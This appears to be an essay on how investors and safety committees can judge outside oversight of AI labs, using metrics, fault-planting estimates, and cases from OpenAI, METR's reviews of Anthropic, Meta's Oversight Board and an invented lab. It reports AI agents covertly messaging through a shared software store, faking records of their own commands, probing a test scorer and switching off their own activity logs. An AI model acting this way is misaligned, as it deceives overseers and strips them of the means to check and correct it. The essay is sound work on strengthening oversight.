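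A new AI lab can also avoid oversight more easily than a new nuclear operator could. A company that bought its first reactor in 1985 needed a licence and insurance, so it could hardly avoid INPO. A lab founded in December 2026 can hire researchers, rent computing power and release a model without joining the Accord or telling anyone who its evaluators are, and the Illinois audit requirement won't apply to it until its annual revenue passes $500 million. Its investors, cloud supplier and first large customers could ask for outside review much earlier, and they would have more influence over a young company than its rivals' example does.

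## Checking whether the oversight works

Investors and customers who ask a lab for outside review also need to know whether the review does any good, and they can track six numbers to find out. The evaluator should publish them, because the lab has more reason to count in its own favor.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for access refused | Refusals and partial answers, as a share of written requests | Evaluators may ask only for what they expect to get |
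| Time to answer a finding | Days until the lab replies in writing, with reasons | A fast reply may be a quick dismissal |
| Share of findings acted on | Findings fixed, grouped by severity | Many small fixes can hide one serious refusal |
| Redactions disputed | Disputed passages, as a share of those removed | An evaluator who wants to be invited back may not object |
| Decisions changed | Releases, training runs or safeguards altered after a finding | A careful lab seldom needs stopping, and management may have planned the change anyway |
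| Problems insiders had missed | Findings absent from the lab's earlier records | Few may mean good safety or weak review |

An evaluator may report few findings because the lab is safe or because the evaluator didn't look hard enough. The safety committee can check which is more likely by planting faults for the evaluator to find. Suppose it hides ten faults in the monitoring records, and the evaluator finds four of them along with two real ones. If real faults are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the evaluator found about 40% of the real faults too, so there are probably about five in all.

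Two evaluators who search the same records separately can make a similar estimate of how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the faults on the first one's list, so its ten are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered. Both methods understate the remaining risk if the most dangerous faults are also the hardest to find, as they may well be when a model is hiding them.

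### The investigation at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a dated log of what the investigators asked OpenAI for after the Hugging Face attack and what they received. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They made three two-day visits. Their evidence was mainly transcripts of what individual agents thought and did, and entries from a shared software store that the agents had used as an unauthorised message board.

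| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Board entries available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete coverage |

On 3 August the three researchers asked for a wider set of records but offered to go ahead without it. OpenAI chose to go ahead because collecting the records would take too long. The researchers then drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen were about the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, estimated that the researchers had roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited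 them back. On 14 August it agreed to provide most of what they wanted. An outsider would have counted OpenAI's decision as a refusal on 5 August, but as a delay ten days later.

With the wider set, the researchers could now link 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in their transcripts. They also learned that agents had faked the record of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. An agent would appear to run one command while a hidden process returned a different result. The examples they found were small tests, and they could not rule out subtler fakes. The faking became one of their main conclusions, along with the size of the message board and the agents' motive, which was mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. We don't know whether OpenAI's own investigators had already noticed the faked commands, so we can't confidently say that insiders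 missed them.

A count of refused requests also misses anything the two sides excluded before the work began. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The investigators got transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. OpenAI responded to the main drafts within one to five days, but those drafts contained no findings about its safeguards.

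The researchers' reliance on AI agents makes their findings less certain. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits to run agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The same model also ran most of the other attacking agents. Its analysis often took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers didn't catch it lying but doubted that they would have noticed. They still thought they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI, which seems right, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

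OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version of the report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. They stand by their conclusions, but say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and handling redactions. Reviewers with this worry may avoid disputing redactions in public, so an absence of public disputes is weak evidence that the redactions were fair.

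According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that the outside researchers published their 91-page report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. That is some evidence of influence, but it is hard to name a decision the investigation changed. OpenAI had already paused some of its training before the outside report appeared.

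### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's assessments of its own models with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in that review and in others published in March, May and November 2026. Its objections to the reasoning were often serious, though a reader who looked only at the conclusions might think METR approves whatever it receives.

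In March METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) argues that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests. It also found little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR read the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report and thought the removals were mostly reasonable. It wanted a more accurate label for one and thought Anthropic could safely publish part of another.

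Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR dropped or downgraded several objections as a result. For example, METR had doubts about a scan meant to find training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. It learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had checked those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. This is a good use of private access, but it makes the share of findings acted on harder to interpret, because METR can drop an objection without Anthropic changing its report or the public seeing the answer.

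In its February risk report, Anthropic based its claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Five employees at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

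METR's original review listed nine problems, and METR expected Anthropic to fix two of them by making clear that one person had not answered and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that the survey asked employees to imagine. Most of the other problems could be fixed only in the next survey, because Anthropic couldn't rerun a February survey in April. A fairer test than counting the fixes is whether later surveys have more participants, neutral wording and a choice of answers below 50%.

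The timing is a more serious weakness, because a review that needs evidence from after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it. METR began this review in March, after Opus 4.6 was public, and published it in May. The review relied in part on the model having been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. METR says that without such outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

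METR does test some models before release, but with less access. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, received no payment, and let Anthropic edit the summary before METR approved the final text. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR used this work to estimate the speedup in AI research at 1.5 times or more. Six weeks later, METR estimated the rate of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the work behind the later estimate as an 11-week investigation that included unreleased models. The two estimates are compatible, but the later one rests on much better evidence.

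The November work produced METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic so far. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a post that thezvi quotes, saying the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its own policy. Outsiders can measure how long Anthropic takes to respond to this finding, counting from 5 November.

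McCandlish's reply suggests that METR told Anthropic little it didn't already suspect. The work would therefore score close to zero on a count of problems that insiders had missed. But the public learned how fast Anthropic was advancing. An outside review can be valuable because it publishes what insiders know, and the count doesn't include that benefit.

By early December, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's embedded evaluators were known to have published a report. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator programme. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's embedded team, but METR had agreed to the review before the announcement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication,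 but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Powers that a body never uses are also worth counting. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but hadn't. The trustees may have thought another review unnecessary because METR was already reviewing two sections. But if they never ask for one, outsiders won't know whether they would ask when management didn't want a review.

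### The Oversight Board's numbers

Meta's Oversight Board has a longer record than any AI evaluator. According to its first annual report, by the end of 2021 Meta had carried out, or reported progress on, two-thirds of the board's 86 recommendations. The board's more recent figure is about three-quarters. It tracks recommendations for years and separates changes Meta has proved with published evidence from those Meta only says it has made. AI evaluators should do the same, because a company can easily report progress on something it never finishes.

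A company's own count of the recommendations it has adopted can be more generous than an outsider's. After the Oversight Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, Facebook said it would fully implement 15 of the 19 recommendations. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek judged the commitments much less impressive than the number in *Facebook's Responses in the Trump Case Are Better Than a Kick in the Teeth, but Not Much*. A company can agree to describe a policy more clearly, or to continue what it already does, and count either as full implementation.

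Counting each recommendation equally also hides the most important refusals. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. That refusal lowers the adoption rate by the same amount as a rejected request for clearer wording, even though it let him keep his audience.

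Counting refused questions is an incomplete measure of access, as the same board's experience shows. In the Trump case, it published how many of its 46 questions Facebook had declined to answer. Months later, leaked documents revealed the scale of cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review and shielded some of those users from the usual penalties. Facebook hadn't mentioned cross-check when it referred the case, and had told the board the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The board concluded that the company had not been fully forthcoming. A misleading answer does more damage than a refusal because the reviewer doesn't know anything is missing.

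The board has found mistakes that Meta had missed. By the end of 2021 the board had shortlisted 130 cases, and when Meta looked at them again, it decided that it had been wrong in 51, or 39%. This shows that asking about a decision can be enough to make a company reconsider it. A count of formal rulings would leave out those corrections. The 39% isn't Meta's overall error rate, since the board deliberately chose difficult cases.

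In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting its Oversight Board. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily. The share of the board's recommendations that Meta adopted didn't fall, because the board had made none about these changes for Meta to reject. This strongly supports critics who call the board a distraction from Meta's larger choices. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if a lab answered every finding about its models but rewrote its safety framework without consulting anyone.

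### An imaginary lab of 200 people

This example uses an imaginary lab, Tarn, and invented figures. Tarn has 200 staff and spends $400 million a year. It is a public benefit corporation with seven directors. A trust of outsiders elects four, and stockholders elect the other three, including the chief executive. Three of the four directors elected by the trust form the safety committee, which has a staff of two analysts and a lawyer. Tarn can't release a model without the committee's written approval, and the full board can't approve a release in its place.

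The committee has hired two evaluators. A non-profit gets $2.4 million a year to keep four people at the lab who look for behaviour that undermines the lab's control of its models. A security firm gets $1.2 million for two people who test the monitors. Another $400,000 pays for repeat tests, bringing the total to $4 million, or 1% of Tarn's spending.

Both evaluators can use the systems that Tarn's risk team uses, except for customer data and legal advice, and can interview any employee in private. They send each finding to the committee and to management at the same time. They can publish 25 days after giving Tarn a draft. Tarn can remove training methods and details that would help attackers, but not conclusions.

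In its second year, Tarn plans to release a model on 1 June. On 25 May the non-profit reports that agents working inside the lab switched off their own activity logs in three of the 4,000 sessions it read. Tarn's engineers think the agents were only freeing disk space. The security firm agrees and recommends a small patch. The non-profit thinks two of the agents knew what the logs were for, and wants four weeks to test earlier checkpoints.

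The chief executive has a reasonable case for going ahead. Waiting until 22 June would cost $12.6 million in sales (21 days at $600,000 a day). If an accident would cost Tarn $500 million, the delay is worth the money only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 2.5 percentage points, and nobody can show that it would. The non-profit replies that this calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. The committee votes two to one to withhold approval until the tests are finished.

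| Date (invented) | Who learns of the dispute | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | The committee, the head of safety and the security firm | The committee can withhold approval |
| 26 May | The chief executive | Argue for release, but not order it |
| 27 May | The other directors and the trustees | Directors can question the committee; trustees can replace the directors they elect |
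| 29 May | All staff | Talk privately to the evaluators or the committee |
| By 9 June | California, if the finding counts as a critical safety incident | Investigate |
| 17 July | The public | Stop buying, or ask questions |

Tarn might have to tell California, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Tarn's lawyers have 15 days to decide whether this finding is serious enough.

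The tests end on 22 June. The earliest checkpoints never switched off the logs, but the final model switched them off in nine of 6,000 trials, mostly when logging slowed its work. The engineers' explanation was therefore partly right, but the patch would have fixed only the disk space. Tarn moves the logs to a machine that the agents can't reach, and the committee approves the release on 26 June. The delay has cost $15 million. Each evaluator gives Tarn a draft on 22 June and publishes on 17 July, so readers can see that the two disagreed. Customers who bought access in the first three weeks didn't know about the dispute. Tarn could have told them by announcing it on the day of the release.

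In a variation on this example, one clause is different, and the evaluators send their findings to the head of safety, who passes on those that seem serious. On 25 May the head of safety accepts the engineers' explanation, has the patch installed within two days and marks the finding closed. The committee reads a summary with no serious findings open and approves the release on 1 June. It still has the power to stop the model but doesn't know of any reason to use it. The non-profit can still publish, but even if it hands over a draft on 25 May, the report comes out on 19 June, 18 days after the release.

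The weaker arrangement looks better on several of the measures. Tarn answers the finding in two days instead of 32, acts on every finding and refuses no requests. The number of decisions changed falls from one to zero, but an outsider could easily take that as a sign that the model was safe. To discover the fault, the outsider would have to ask how many findings the committee had received directly from an evaluator.
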